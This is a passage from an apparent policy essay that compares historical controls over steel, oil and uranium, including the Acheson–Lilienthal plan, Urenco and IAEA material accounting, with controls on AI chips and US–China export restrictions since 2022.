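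The production quotas collapsed in the Depression. In 1933, the year Hitler took power, the four founding countries set up a new cartel. *A Case of Continuity* (Gillingham, 1979) describes its main innovation as a clear separation between exports and domestic sales. The new quotas covered only exports, so German mills could sell as much steel as they liked to German arms makers. The cartel did well as a business, and by 1938 it controlled 85% of the world market, according to Berger (2007).

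German rearmament even benefited the other members. Gillingham writes that demand inside Germany was so strong that German firms could not fill their quotas and had spare shares to give to eager partners. The foreign firms that knew the German industry best therefore had a commercial reason not to complain.

France had little to threaten Germany with, as it would again in 1951. Ruhr mines normally supplied four fifths of the coking coal that Lorraine's steelworks needed, while German steelmakers were replacing French iron ore with richer Swedish ore. By 1938 Germany imported nearly 9 million tons of ore from Sweden and only 5 million from France. In Gillingham's view, the French steelmakers' only significant bargaining chip was France's political and military power.

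The cartel had no public authority behind it. Its members were firms and trade associations, which could fine one another but could not give orders to a government. Its auditors counted tons of steel, but nobody had the right to ask what the steel was for. French engineers often visited German plants, but Berger reports that on a visit in January 1937 their hosts hinted that such visits had become difficult for military reasons. The engineers were guests and could not insist on access, whereas the High Authority of 1951 would at least have had a legal right to enter the steelworks.

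The German steel firms could not have restrained their government even if they had wanted to. Ernst Poensgen, who led the German group in the cartel, wrote the memoir *Hitler and the Ruhr Industrialists* in 1945 to defend himself and his colleagues. He recalls that Hitler took no interest in the cartel and probably did not know it existed. In 1937 Hermann Göring, who was in charge of preparing the German economy for war, expropriated most of the iron mines at Salzgitter and founded a state steelworks there. The private firms feared excess capacity and prepared a memorandum with a more modest plan. Göring telegraphed them that the memorandum amounted to sabotage, and about 90% of them refused to sign it. Poensgen had good reason to exaggerate his resistance, and he admits that the Ruhr industrialists did all they could to increase arms production once war broke out. But Gillingham also reports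 that the firms resisted the steelworks and that Göring built it anyway.

François de Wendel, head of the French steelmakers' association, expected little from the pact politically. He remarked in 1926 that similar agreements had existed before 1914 and had prevented nothing. The cartel's representatives last met in Liège in June 1939 and planned to meet again in Munich that October.

### Japan's oil

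Japan had been fighting in China since 1937 and relied largely on American oil. Defense Media Network's *The "Noose Around Japan's Neck"* puts the American share of Japan's oil imports at about 80%. The United States ended its trade treaty with Japan in January 1940. In July 1941 Japanese troops occupied southern Indochina, a French colony from which they could reach British Malaya and the oil fields of the Dutch East Indies. President Roosevelt responded by freezing Japanese assets in the United States.

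Historians disagree about whether Roosevelt meant the freeze to stop all oil. According to The Globalist's *The Day That Lives in Infamy*, Dean Acheson, then an assistant secretary of state, turned the freeze into a full embargo, and Roosevelt let this stand, apparently because he feared looking like an appeaser. Lehmann (2009) argues that the embargo was deliberate and grew out of a policy dating from the years after the First World War. An article in the US National Archives' Prologue Magazine rejects the further claim that Roosevelt was trying to goad Japan into attacking. Lehmann and the article could both be right, since a government can impose an embargo deliberately and still hope to avoid war.

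Japan had seen the danger and built up a reserve. CIMSEC, a naval affairs website, puts it at around 54 million barrels, including 29 million for the navy. Japan used more than 32 million barrels in 1941 and produced only about 3 million itself. These figures allow a rough estimate of how long the reserve would last.

| Stock counted | With no new supply | With home production |
|---|---|---|
| All 54 million barrels | 20 months | 22 months |
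| The 25 million outside the navy's reserve | 9 months | 10 months |

Japan's leaders met before the Emperor on 6 September 1941 to decide what to do. In his speech there as president of the Planning Board, *Appendix No 5*, Suzuki (1941) warned that liquid fuel would run out by the following June or July, however strictly the government rationed civilian use. He gave no breakdown, but nine or ten months is close to the lower row of the table, so he may not have counted the navy's reserve.

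Suzuki also estimated that if Japanese troops secured the main points in Southeast Asia within three or four months, Japan would get some petroleum from there after about six months, but would need two years to make full use of the region's resources. If he counted the six months from the start of the campaign, Japan had to attack by December or January to get any new oil before its stocks ran out.

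The navy had another reason to hurry. In *Appendix No 3*, his speech to the same meeting, the naval chief of staff Nagano (1941) said that Japan's stocks were falling every day while American preparations advanced at great speed. He thought Japan would find it hard to oppose the United States by the second half of 1942. He was not confident of winning even an early war. He admitted that Japan could not invade the United States or break its will, and that it wanted a long war least of all. But if war was coming anyway, he thought Japan should quickly seize the resources it would need.

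The meeting set early October as the deadline for diplomacy. If there was no prospect by then of meeting Japan's demands through talks, Japan would decide on war at once, according to the University of Virginia Law Library's *Decision Following the Imperial Conference of September 6, 1941 (Tentative Translation)*. JACAR's *The 6th Imperial Conference*, a note from a Japanese archive, adds that military preparations were to be complete around the end of October while talks continued. Japan attacked Pearl Harbor on 7 December.

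### How a cut-off can provoke an attack

American officials had thought such an attack would be irrational, because the United States had about ten times Japan's industrial capacity. *Japan's Decision for War in 1941* (Record, 2009) quotes Acheson as saying that no rational Japanese could expect anything but disaster from it. But with the oil cut off, Japan's leaders were choosing between fighting soon, fighting later with less oil, and giving in. Each month of peace under the embargo made fighting soon look better than fighting later.

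In terms of the racing test, Japan planned to shorten its oil shortage by conquering oil fields, and its stockpile gave the navy the fuel to reach them. A cut-off is therefore especially dangerous when the target has enough in reserve to fight a short war and can seize another source nearby. Captured chip factories would probably be less useful than oil wells, because they need foreign machines and materials to keep running.

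The American terms made giving in look almost as bad as war. Record writes that Washington would restore trade only if Japan withdrew from both Indochina and China, which in effect meant giving up its empire. Even if Japan had agreed, it would still have depended on American oil, and nothing in the offer would have prevented another embargo with further demands. This is also a commitment problem, but here the supplier's promise is in doubt. Joint control could in principle have helped by letting the supplier stop deliveries only on agreed grounds, but the United States would hardly have given a vote over its oil to a government that was conquering China.

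The embargo may have affected when the war began more than whether it did. Record thinks Japan's ambitions and its alliance with Germany had probably made war with the United States inevitable by the end of 1941. Continued oil sales would also have supplied Japan's war in China. Record's case that the embargo provoked Japan is convincing, but it does not follow that the United States could have kept the peace by continuing to sell.

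### Copeland's theory of trade expectations

Liberal writers on trade tend to argue that dependence makes war too costly, while realists reply that it makes states fear being cut off. *Economic Interdependence and War* (Copeland 1996) argues that either can be right, depending on what the dependent state expects. Dependence gives it a reason to stay at peace as long as it expects trade to continue, but a reason to seize what it needs while it still can if it expects trade to end.

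A simple calculation illustrates the idea. Suppose trade is worth *B* to a state, losing it costs *L*, and war is worth *W*, which is normally negative. If the state thinks trade will continue with probability *r*, it prefers peace when

*rB* − (1 − *r*)*L* > *W*.

Let war be worth −4. If *B* and *L* are both 10, the state prefers peace as long as it thinks trade has more than a 30% chance of continuing. If *B* and *L* are both 2, it prefers peace even when it is certain of an embargo, because losing trade would hurt less than fighting. Heavy dependence can therefore lead to war only if the state also becomes pessimistic about trade continuing.

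Japan in 1941 fits this theory well. It avoided war with the United States while the oil was arriving and chose war within months of losing it. But Japan had invaded China while American oil was still flowing, and American sanctions were largely a response to its expansion. Suzuki told the conference that he had been trying to free the economy from foreign supplies since the war in China began. Japan's pessimism about trade was therefore partly a result of its own aggression, so the theory explains the timing of the attack on the Americans better than the ambitions behind it.

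The steel cartel is a harder case. Its members expected business to go on, and Germany armed regardless. Copeland, who applied his theory to Germany before both world wars, could answer that the German government was worried about its overall access to food and raw materials, and that one healthy export cartel did not change that. Göring's decision to mine poor German ore at great expense is consistent with this. But a government that has already decided on war also has good reason to expect its imports to stop, so we can't tell from the mines whether pessimism about trade led to the war plans or resulted from them.

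If Copeland is right about Japan, threatening to cut off a state's supplies deters it only if it believes they are safe as long as it complies. Repeatedly tightening supply, as the United States has done with export controls on chips since 2022, may weaken that belief.

### What the statistics measure

Two cases can't settle whether trade generally restrains states, but political scientists have tested this on large numbers of country pairs. Most of their studies count militarized disputes, in which one state threatens, displays or uses force against another. An arms race alone does not count, so Germany could rearm for years without appearing in such data, until it threatened a neighbour or moved troops against one. The studies are therefore evidence about arms races only if the same things restrain both arms races and disputes.

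The best-known result linking trade to peace comes from Oneal and Russett (1997), in *The Classical Liberals Were Right*. They studied pairs of countries from 1950 to 1985, concentrating on neighbours and on pairs that included a major power. They measured trade between the two as a share of each country's GDP and used the lower share, on the theory that the less dependent country is freer to start a conflict. Pairs with more trade had fewer disputes, even after controlling for democracy, alliances and relative power.

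Barbieri (1996), in *Economic Interdependence*, had reached nearly the opposite conclusion for 1870 to 1938. Extensive economic ties made disputes more likely but had little effect on whether full-scale wars broke out, while low or moderate ties between equally dependent partners seemed to reduce disputes. The disagreement comes partly from the period and partly from the measure. Barbieri measured the share of a country's total trade that went to one partner. A country whose trade is 5% of its GDP, with four fifths of that trade going to one neighbour, looks very dependent by Barbieri's measure but scores only 4% by Oneal and Russett's.

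Governments and firms may also trade less with countries they expect to fight, which would make trade seem to prevent more conflict than it does. Keshk, Pollins and Reuveny (2004), in *Trade Still Follows the Flag*, estimated the effects of trade and conflict on each other together and found that conflict reduced trade but trade did not reduce conflict. Hegre, Oneal and Russett (2010) replied in *Trade Does Promote Peace* that trade does reduce conflict once the model properly accounts for countries' size and distance from each other.

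Gartzke (2007), in *The Capitalist Peace*, suggested that researchers had been studying the wrong kind of economic tie. He compared pairs of countries from 1950 to 1992, measuring how freely governments let capital cross their borders. Open capital markets were associated with fewer disputes, while trade no longer had a clear effect. One possible reason is that making threats scares off investors, and a rival can take a threat seriously without a fight because it costs the leader investment. This would help with the problem of private information but do much less for a commitment problem.

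The study closest to the question of joint control is *Make Trade Not War?* by Martin, Mayer and Thoenig (2008), which covers military conflicts from 1950 to 2000. They found that two countries were less likely to fight if they traded more with each other, but more likely to fight if they traded more with the rest of the world. Their explanation is that a country with many other partners loses less when it falls out with one of them. Germany's switch from French to Swedish ore shows how this can happen with a single input. If the same reasoning applies to arms racing, which they did not test, joint control of an input will restrain the members less as they find other suppliers.

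## Joint ownership of uranium plants: the American plan of 1946, Eurodif and Urenco

In 1946 the United States proposed an international authority that would own the world's uranium mines and every plant able to make material for a bomb. The plan was far more ambitious than the coal and steel pool, and governments never agreed to it. European countries later set up two smaller ventures, Eurodif and Urenco, in which several states shared uranium plants.

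Only about 0.7% of natural uranium is uranium-235, the kind that can sustain the chain reaction in a bomb. Nearly all the rest is uranium-238. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235, usually to 3–5% for power stations and about 90% for weapons. The other bomb material, plutonium, forms when uranium-238 absorbs neutrons in a reactor.

### Why inspectors alone would fail

Dean Acheson, then under secretary of state, chaired an American committee on controlling atomic energy, which gave the work to five consultants. David Lilienthal, head of the Tennessee Valley Authority, a public power company, led the group. Its best-known member was J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the laboratory that designed the first bombs. *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946), usually called the Acheson–Lilienthal report, set out their plan.

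The consultants unanimously gave up on the plan they started with, which was to ban atomic weapons, let each country develop atomic energy for peaceful purposes, and send inspectors to check. Making fuel and making bombs involve many of the same steps, so inspectors would have to work out what a government meant to do with a plant it was allowed to run. Guarding a single diffusion plant (a type of enrichment plant) against diversion would take an estimated 300 inspectors. They would have to check on people, probably including students, as well as meters, and they would see industrial secrets. The consultants thought Americans would find this as obnoxious as anyone else.

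They also doubted that good scientists would take the job. Pure policing was dreary work, and they feared it would attract the kind of man who had joined the Prohibition squads. An inspectorate that did no research would soon fall behind, and it could hardly search for a factory that used a principle unknown to its staff. Above all, they thought that as long as countries competed to run dangerous plants, each would suspect the others of cheating, and this suspicion would give them a reason to start secret programs.

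The consultants proposed that only an international authority be allowed to mine or enrich uranium. A mine or enrichment plant opened by anyone else would then be a violation, whatever its owner planned to do with the uranium. Inspectors would no longer have to judge motives, and any unauthorised plant would be a warning. The consultants accepted that someone might hide a single operation, but they thought a whole secret program, from the mine to the bomb, would be too big to conceal.

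In terms of Coe and Vaynman's theory of arms control, such a rule reduces how much inspectors need to see but does not remove the danger that they will see too much. The authority's geologists would still have needed a standing right to survey any region where uranium might be found. In 1946 this would have meant surveying the Soviet Union when only the United States had atomic bombs, and a Soviet general could reasonably have worried that the surveys would help the Americans choose targets.

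### What the authority would own

The plan relied on uranium being indispensable for making a bomb. Thorium, which is more abundant, can also yield bomb material, but only with a fairly large amount of uranium to start the process. The consultants therefore decided whether each activity should be international or national by how far it took a country towards a bomb.

| Activity | Who would run it | Why |
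|---|---|---|
| Mining and refining uranium | The authority | Nobody can make a bomb without it |
| Enriching uranium, making and extracting plutonium | The authority | The product can go into bombs |
| Research on atomic explosives | The authority | It had to learn of new dangers first |
| Power reactors using treated fuel | Countries, under licence | Two or three years from diversion to a few bombs |
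| Small research reactors | Countries, under licence | Too little material for a bomb |
| Radioactive tracers for medicine and science | Countries | No use in weapons |

The fuel would be "denatured", or mixed with another form of the same element to make it unsuitable for bombs. The authority would lease it out and keep ownership. But making this fuel also produced power, and the consultants calculated that dangerous plants would have to generate about one kilowatt for every kilowatt from a safe reactor. Roughly half of the world's atomic power would therefore have remained an international monopoly.

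The public soon put too much faith in denaturing. In April 1946 a group of leading scientists from the wartime bomb project, including Oppenheimer, issued a clarification through the US State Department's *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* (1946). They wrote that building plants to reverse denaturing and processing enough material for a significant number of bombs would take one to three years, but that if such plants already existed in secret, bomb production could become significant within months. They added that some denatured material could still make a weapon, though a much weaker one.

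Uranium proved a more durable choice of material to control. The consultants thought people might never learn to release energy on earth by fusing light atoms, as the sun does, but the United States did so in a hydrogen bomb test in 1952. Control of uranium would still have worked, because a hydrogen bomb needs an ordinary atomic bomb to set it off.

### Plants in several countries and a year's warning

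An authority without an army could not have stopped a government from taking over a plant on its own territory. The consultants admitted this and thought that a United Nations guard would be little more than a token. They proposed spreading the plants and stockpiles among countries, so that if one state seized those within its borders, the others would still have similar ones. Security would come before economics in deciding which countries got a plant, though each host could choose the site and distribute the electricity. The authority would keep as little bomb-ready material in stock as practical.

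*A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy*, reproduced by Famous Trials, estimated that a state would need "a year or more" after a seizure to make enough bombs to affect a war. That would give other countries time to prepare.

Under the racing test, spreading the plants would have restrained a cheating state by shrinking its lead, because its rivals could start making bombs too, whereas a cut-off increases what the state loses. The lead equals the rivals' delay in responding, plus the time they need to make bombs, minus the time the seizing state needs. The table gives these times in months, using the consultants' figure of one year where it applies and invented figures elsewhere.

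| Situation | Seizing state needs | Rivals' delay | Rivals need | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rivals have similar plants | 12 | 2 | 12 | 2 |
| Same, but the seizing state prepared in secret | 3 | 2 | 12 | 11 |
| Rivals have no plants | 12 | 2 | 48 | 38 |

The arrangement protects very well against a seizure by an unprepared state, but much less well if the state has secretly built the workshops that turn bomb material into bombs. It also replaces one arms race with the threat of another, because after a seizure the other countries would protect themselves by building the weapons that the plan was meant to prevent.

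### Baruch's changes and the Soviet answer

Bernard Baruch, a financier whom President Truman chose to represent the United States, presented the plan to the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission on 14 June 1946. His speech, in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), kept most of the consultants' scheme, but he asked for "managerial control or ownership" of dangerous plants, although the consultants had insisted on ownership. He also added fixed penalties for having a bomb or separating material for one, seizing the authority's property, obstructing its work, and running dangerous projects without its permission.

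Under the United Nations Charter, each of the five great powers could veto action by the Security Council, but Baruch did not want the veto to shield a country that broke this agreement from punishment. He argued that there would be no time for long debates. A state that seized a plant might have a bomb in twelve months, and perhaps much sooner if it had prepared in secret. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory, the original plan had relied on openness and cooperation instead of immediate punishment.

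Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, offered an alternative. His *Draft international convention to prohibit the production and employment of weapons* (1946) would simply have banned atomic weapons. Countries would destroy their existing bombs within three months and pass laws within six to punish violations severely, according to *Russian Views on Atomic Energy*, a newspaper report in Papers Past. Only the United States had any bombs at the time. In July Gromyko told a committee that the Americans greatly exaggerated the importance of inspection, and that the Security Council could impose sanctions on violators, according to N.Z. Press Association's *Atomic Energy Control*. The Soviet Union would have kept its veto in the Council.

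The Dutch delegate, Eelco van Kleffens, replied that bans alone had a poor record. His example, reported in Papers Past's *Soviet's Proposal*, was the 1925 protocol against gas and bacterial weapons. Thirty countries had signed it, but all the major states had gone on researching these weapons and held large stocks of them.

The two proposals differed most in who had to act first. The Americans would have given up their bombs only after the controls were working, and the authority's first big task would have been to take control of uranium, including Soviet uranium. The Soviet draft would have disarmed the United States before any inspector had visited the Soviet Union. Both proposals faced the commitment problem, because each government was asking the other to rely on a promise about the future.

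### Why the plan failed

At the end of 1946 the Commission approved a report containing Baruch's proposals by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The Soviet veto in the Security Council prevented its adoption. OSTI's *international control*, a US Energy Department history, calls the plan "a dead letter by early 1947" and blames both sides. The United States was bringing its soldiers home and wanted to keep its bombs as a counterweight to Soviet troops in Europe, while the Soviet Union would not give up its veto.

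Baruch's demand on the veto gave Moscow a respectable reason to refuse. If the veto was what mattered, the demand damaged a plan that might otherwise have had a chance. It also added little to the deterrent, because punishing a great power that had seized a uranium plant would probably have meant war, and countries prepared to fight could have done so without the Security Council's permission.

But the Soviet government had other objections, and in October 1946 its foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, publicly condemned the plan as a device to preserve the American monopoly. He had a point, because Barnard and colleagues had assured American readers that if the scheme collapsed during the transition, the plants would still be in the United States and the country would be in a favourable position. Boudreaux and colleagues, whose work is reviewed in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*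 (Hatz, 2025), conclude that the Soviet Union rejected the plan for this reason. They contrast the plan with the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), which the superpowers backed in the late 1960s, once each could destroy the other and both wanted to stop the weapons from spreading.

A third possibility is that no plan would have worked because Stalin was determined to have a bomb. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, based on papers from Stalin's own files, points out that he had launched a crash program in August 1945, months before the American consultants met. In November 1946 he approved a Soviet proposal for permanent international control with special inspection bodies. The offer may have been mostly for show, since a Soviet scientific adviser had warned shortly before that the delegation's position was weak because it seemed to oppose all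 verification. Gromyko reflected some forty years later that Stalin would certainly not have given up his bomb and knew Truman would not give up his.

*International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) covers the years 1944 to 1951. According to Hatz's summary, it attributes the failure to a combination of causes, including Cold War tensions, fears for sovereignty, too much secrecy and American domestic politics. Judging by the Soviet papers, Stalin's determination is the most convincing single explanation, although he had good reason to distrust the offer. A fairer sequence might have tested him, but nobody proposed one that both governments could accept.

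### Ownership without possession: Euratom and Eurodif

Western Europe adopted international ownership in a much weaker form. The 1957 treaty that founded Euratom, the European Atomic Energy Community, made the Community the legal owner of its members' enriched uranium and plutonium, apart from military material. But the companies and governments holding the material kept an unlimited right to use and consume it, as long as they followed the treaty's rules. The treaty also gave Euratom a supply agency with the exclusive right to conclude supply contracts, and inspectors to check the material. Legal title gave the Community grounds for inspecting, but it would have done little to stop a government from keeping the uranium it held.

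France, Italy, Belgium, Spain and Sweden founded Eurodif in 1973 to build a large, jointly owned enrichment plant at Tricastin in southern France. Sweden soon withdrew, and Iran, then an ally of the West under the Shah, took its place in 1975. Iran owned 40% of a French-Iranian company that owned 25% of Eurodif, an indirect stake of 10%. It also lent about a billion dollars towards the plant and expected a tenth of the output.

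After the revolution of 1979, Iran's new government stopped paying and cancelled much of the Shah's nuclear program. It later asked for its money back and for enriched uranium. France delivered no uranium, and the two governments argued over the loan until a settlement in 1991. Iran remained a shareholder throughout, but it could not gain access to the plant through inspections, outvote the French owners or take any uranium home. The loan was a hostage in Schelling's sense, but only Iran had given one, and it had nothing of comparable value to withhold from France.

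Iranian officials have since cited Eurodif as proof that their country must enrich its own uranium. The case is weaker than they suggest, because Iran had broken off the arrangement first and had no working power reactor that needed the fuel. France's other partners received their fuel. Still, Eurodif shows that a country with a minority share in a plant abroad depends on the host's willingness to deliver. Having the plant on its own soil also made the arrangement safe for France, which never had to give Iran the technology.

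### Urenco and the Treaty of Almelo

Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands shared ownership and oversight of uranium enrichment as well as its output. All three had been developing the gas centrifuge, a fast-spinning cylinder that separates uranium-235 from the slightly heavier uranium-238. On 4 March 1970 they signed the Treaty of Almelo, which led to the founding of Urenco. The treaty, published as *Agreement between the United Kingdom of Great Britain and Northern Ireland* (Her Majesty's Stationery Office, 1971), gives each country the right to an equal interest in the joint companies and places the companies under a Joint Committee of the three governments.

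The Committee decides unanimously. It must approve the sites of major plants and any transfer of technology, equipment or enriched uranium to other countries. It also settles questions about secrecy and safeguards, which are checks that the material is used only for peaceful purposes. The companies must carry out its directives. No member may exploit centrifuges commercially outside the partnership. A government that wants to start its own commercial research must first offer the project to the joint companies, which have four months to take it up.

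The members also agreed that nothing from the project would help any state without nuclear weapons, including West Germany and the Netherlands, to get them. The joint companies would not be allowed to produce weapons-grade uranium for bombs. After ten years any member could leave on a year's notice, but the rules on weapons, safeguards and secrecy would continue to apply until the three had made arrangements to preserve them. The joint companies would also have to fill orders from customers in the member countries, as long as someone in the customer's country paid any extra cost that the companies and the other governments would not cover.

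Baruch wanted to get rid of the Security Council veto, which could have shielded a violator from punishment. Urenco has worked for more than fifty years with a veto for every member. Its veto, used in the Joint Committee, lets any one government stop an export that it considers dangerous. The treaty is much weaker against a member that cheats. Its articles set no penalty, and a member can block arbitration on security grounds. A German government that seized the centrifuges on its soil would have had more to fear from its NATO allies than from the treaty.

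### The black box rule and Khan's theft

Urenco's members later let other countries host centrifuges without sharing how to make them. An agreement signed in Washington in 1992, quoted in a later Laka Foundation document, covers a Urenco plant in Eunice, New Mexico. The 2005 Treaty of Cardiff made a similar arrangement for France. According to Urenco, these treaties apply the Almelo conditions in the United States and France.

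Under the "black box" rule, the host may run the plant but may not study the centrifuges. Operators feed in uranium, draw off the product and watch the instruments. Only cleared staff from the manufacturer may assemble, open or repair a centrifuge. France accepted these terms even though its state-controlled company Areva became joint owner of the manufacturer. This joint venture does the research and builds the centrifuges (Tractatenblad, the Dutch treaty series, 2005).

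Because the rule makes the host depend on the supplier for new machines, the host would need longer to replace them after a cut-off. The cut-off would still be slow to take effect, since good centrifuges can run for well over a decade and a host that seized them could go on enriching for as long as it had uranium to feed in. The rule's main value is that a host that seizes a plant does not gain the knowledge to build another.

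Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, got that knowledge without seizing anything. From 1972 to 1975 he worked in Amsterdam for a subcontractor of Urenco's Dutch partner, where he helped to translate German centrifuge documents. He returned to Pakistan with designs and the names of suppliers and led its enrichment program. Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in 1998. Khan's network also sold centrifuge technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. Iran got nothing from the Eurodif plant it had helped to pay for, but its first centrifuges descended from the Urenco designs Khan had taken, although it had no share in Urenco.

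Sealing the centrifuges would not have stopped Khan, because he worked for the people who designed them. Sharing the development among three countries and their subcontractors had given more people access. But Pakistan still needed more than twenty years and a large industrial effort to get from stolen designs to a weapons test, so controlling the plants and materials caused delay even after the secrets had leaked.

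### How the IAEA counts uranium

The world eventually chose the system that Lilienthal's group had rejected, in which countries own their plants and inspectors check them. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, does the checking. Under the NPT, states without nuclear weapons have to declare all their nuclear material, and the agency keeps accounts of it much as an auditor would. For each plant and period, the missing amount *M* is

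*M* = *B* + *I* − *O* − *E*,

where *B* is the stock at the beginning, *I* what came in, *O* what went out and *E* the stock at the end. A plant that starts with 500 kg, receives 200 kg and ships 180 kg should have 520 kg left. If inspectors measure 517 kg, then 3 kg is missing. Seals and cameras help to show whether anyone has moved material between inspections.

The agency judges the result against a "significant quantity", roughly enough material to make one bomb. This is 8 kg of plutonium, or 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. For material ready for use in weapons, inspectors aim to detect the loss of that amount within one month. They allow three months for plutonium still in used reactor fuel and a year for low-enriched uranium, because these need more processing.

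Measurement error is the main difficulty in large plants. A plant that handled 8,000 kg of plutonium a year and measured it to within 0.5% could be off by 40 kg, enough for five bombs. Checking the inventory every month would reduce the error to 3.3 kg per check, which would expose a sudden theft of 8 kg but could miss the same amount taken over three months. Tanks can be hidden in steel statistics in the same way, but careful measurement helps much more at the scale of a plutonium plant.

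Timing is a second difficulty. By the agency's estimates, a state could turn highly enriched uranium metal into bomb parts in seven to ten days, well inside the one-month target. Inspectors would have more warning if the state started with low-enriched uranium, but less than the term "low-enriched" implies. Natural uranium contains about 140 atoms of uranium-238 for every atom of uranium-235. Enriching it to 4% removes all but 24 of those 140, so a country with a civilian enrichment plant has already done a large part of the work of producing weapons-grade uranium.

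Accounts also cover only the material that inspectors know about. Iraq pursued a bomb in the 1980s partly at undeclared sites while the IAEA checked its declared material. After inspectors uncovered the program in 1991, the agency drew up an additional protocol that gives it more information and wider access, but states can decline to join. Eight decades after the Acheson–Lilienthal report, only nine countries have nuclear weapons, a far better result than the report predicted for a system like this. Alliances are part of the reason, since countries such as West Germany and Japan could rely on American protection.

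### A consortium with Iran

Iran's enrichment program revived the idea of joint ownership in 2025. In talks mediated by Oman that spring, American and Iranian negotiators discussed a consortium that would enrich uranium for Iran and neighbours such as Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. The two sides disagreed about where the plant would be. The United States wanted Iran to stop enriching on its own soil, while Iran said a consortium could supplement its own plants but not replace them.

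The disagreement was over where to put the plant. If it were abroad, Iran would again have to trust a host country to deliver, as it had with Eurodif. If it were in Iran, the partners would have to trust Iran not to seize it, and the black box rule would protect them less than it protects Urenco, because Iranian engineers already know how to build centrifuges. Giving several Gulf states similar plants would have followed the logic of the 1946 American plan, but it would also have brought more countries close to being able to build a bomb.

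Israel attacked Iran's nuclear sites on 13 June 2025, and the United States bombed three of them nine days later. The governments still had not agreed on a consortium when United Nations sanctions on Iran came back into force that September.

### How chips compare with uranium

AI chips resemble uranium in the ways that matter most for finding and counting them. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield 2024) argues that they are even easier to control at the source. Each dual-use good that nuclear exporters jointly restrict has 6 to 59 producers worldwide, while many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three. Large data centers are also hard to hide. Belfield estimates that by 2030 the largest training run could need tens of millions of chips and 5 gigawatts of power, as much as a city of a million people uses.

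| Feature | Uranium | AI chips |
|---|---|---|
| Source | Deposits in many countries | A few firms and plants |
| Civilian and military versions | Enrichment level separates them, up to a point | The same chip serves both |
| Dangerous amount | About 25 kg of uranium-235 | No fixed number |
| Effect of a cut-off | Reactors run out of fuel | Installed chips keep working |
| What it makes | Bombs, each needing more material | Software that its owner can copy |

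IAEA-style accounting is harder to apply to chips because no fixed amount of computing makes a model dangerous. A state with too few chips can roughly compensate by running them longer, whereas a state with a small fraction of the uranium needed for a bomb gains nothing by waiting. Computation is the number of chips multiplied by their speed and running time, so if a training run takes 100,000 chips 100 days, 10,000 of them could do it in 1,000 days, provided they have enough memory. Regulators have used 10<sup>26</sup> arithmetic operations as the point at which a model needs extra scrutiny, but that number is a proxy for danger, not a physical threshold. Belfield expects it to rise so that it catches only the largest models, but safety would require it to fall if developers learn to get dangerous abilities from less computing.

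Inspectors could count a country's chips and still misjudge what it had achieved with them. Rendall and colleagues point out that AI, unlike planes or missiles, "escapes easy counting", and that tests of AI systems' abilities are imprecise. Hatz lists other differences that critics of the nuclear comparison have raised, including AI's wide use across the economy, the leading role of private companies, and disagreement about how dangerous AI is. The 1946 consultants could leave medicine and most research under national control because little of that work brought anyone closer to a bomb, but an authority that owned all the large data centers would be running a good part of the civilian economy.

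Like Katzke and Futerman, Belfield acknowledges that control would weaken if developers needed fewer chips or could spread training over many sites. Controls on uranium didn't have this problem, since even the hydrogen bomb needed uranium. Theft is also more serious for AI. Someone who steals a finished AI model can run it at once on chips they already own, whereas Pakistan had to build an industry before it could use the designs Khan stole.

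## American chips and Chinese rare earths, 2022 to 2026

The United States and China depend on each other for things their armed forces need. Chinese AI companies want chips that American firms design and Taiwanese plants make. American factories need Chinese rare earths, a group of 17 metals used in the magnets of electric cars, disk drives and guided missiles. Since 2022 each government has partly cut off the other's supply and then partly eased its restrictions. No international authority for AI chips exists, and neither government has a say in how the other manages its supply, so the episode tests what mutual dependence can do without joint control.

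### Weaponized interdependence

The political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman named this kind of pressure in a 2019 article, *Weaponized Interdependence*. They pointed out that most connections in global networks of finance, data and production run through a few central points, because newcomers gain by joining where everyone else already is. A government with legal authority over a central point can watch what passes through it, which Farrell and Newman call the panopticon effect, or cut others off, which they call the chokepoint effect. One of their examples is SWIFT, the Belgian messaging service that banks use to arrange international payments. In 2012 the European Union, under American pressure, made SWIFT disconnect Iranian banks, and Iran then had great trouble getting paid for its oil.

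On this theory, how much two countries trade matters less than whether one controls a point that the other cannot get around. The United States has such control through a legal rule that requires an American licence for many foreign-made chips if their makers used American software or machines, even though it neither makes the best lithography machines nor runs the leading chip foundries. China's position rests more on processing than on mining. In 2024, according to the International Energy Agency, China mined about 60% of the world's magnet rare earths, refined about 90% of them, and made an even larger share of the strongest magnets. Until April 2025, the main American mine, at Mountain Pass in California, sent much of its output to China for processing.

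Licensing also lets a government collect information about foreign companies. In 2025, Western companies complained that Chinese officials wanted details of their products and customers before approving shipments. Coe and Vaynman's worry that inspection exposes secrets applies here too, although these companies had not agreed to be inspected and received no right to inspect in return.

### From the first chip controls to the truce

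| Date | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Requires licences for advanced AI chips and chipmaking machines | |
| Summer 2023 | | Requires licences for gallium and germanium, two metals used in chips |
| October 2023 | Extends the controls to chips that Nvidia had weakened to comply | |
| December 2024 | Restricts high-bandwidth memory | Bans gallium and germanium exports to the United States |
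| April 2025 | Raises tariffs and blocks Nvidia's H20 chip | Requires licences for seven rare earths |
| May to July 2025 | Restricts chip-design software, then lifts this and allows the H20 | Approves more rare-earth exports |
| September and October 2025 | Extends its blacklist to subsidiaries | Extends its controls to foreign goods containing Chinese rare earths |
| November 2025 | Suspends the subsidiaries rule | Suspends the October controls |

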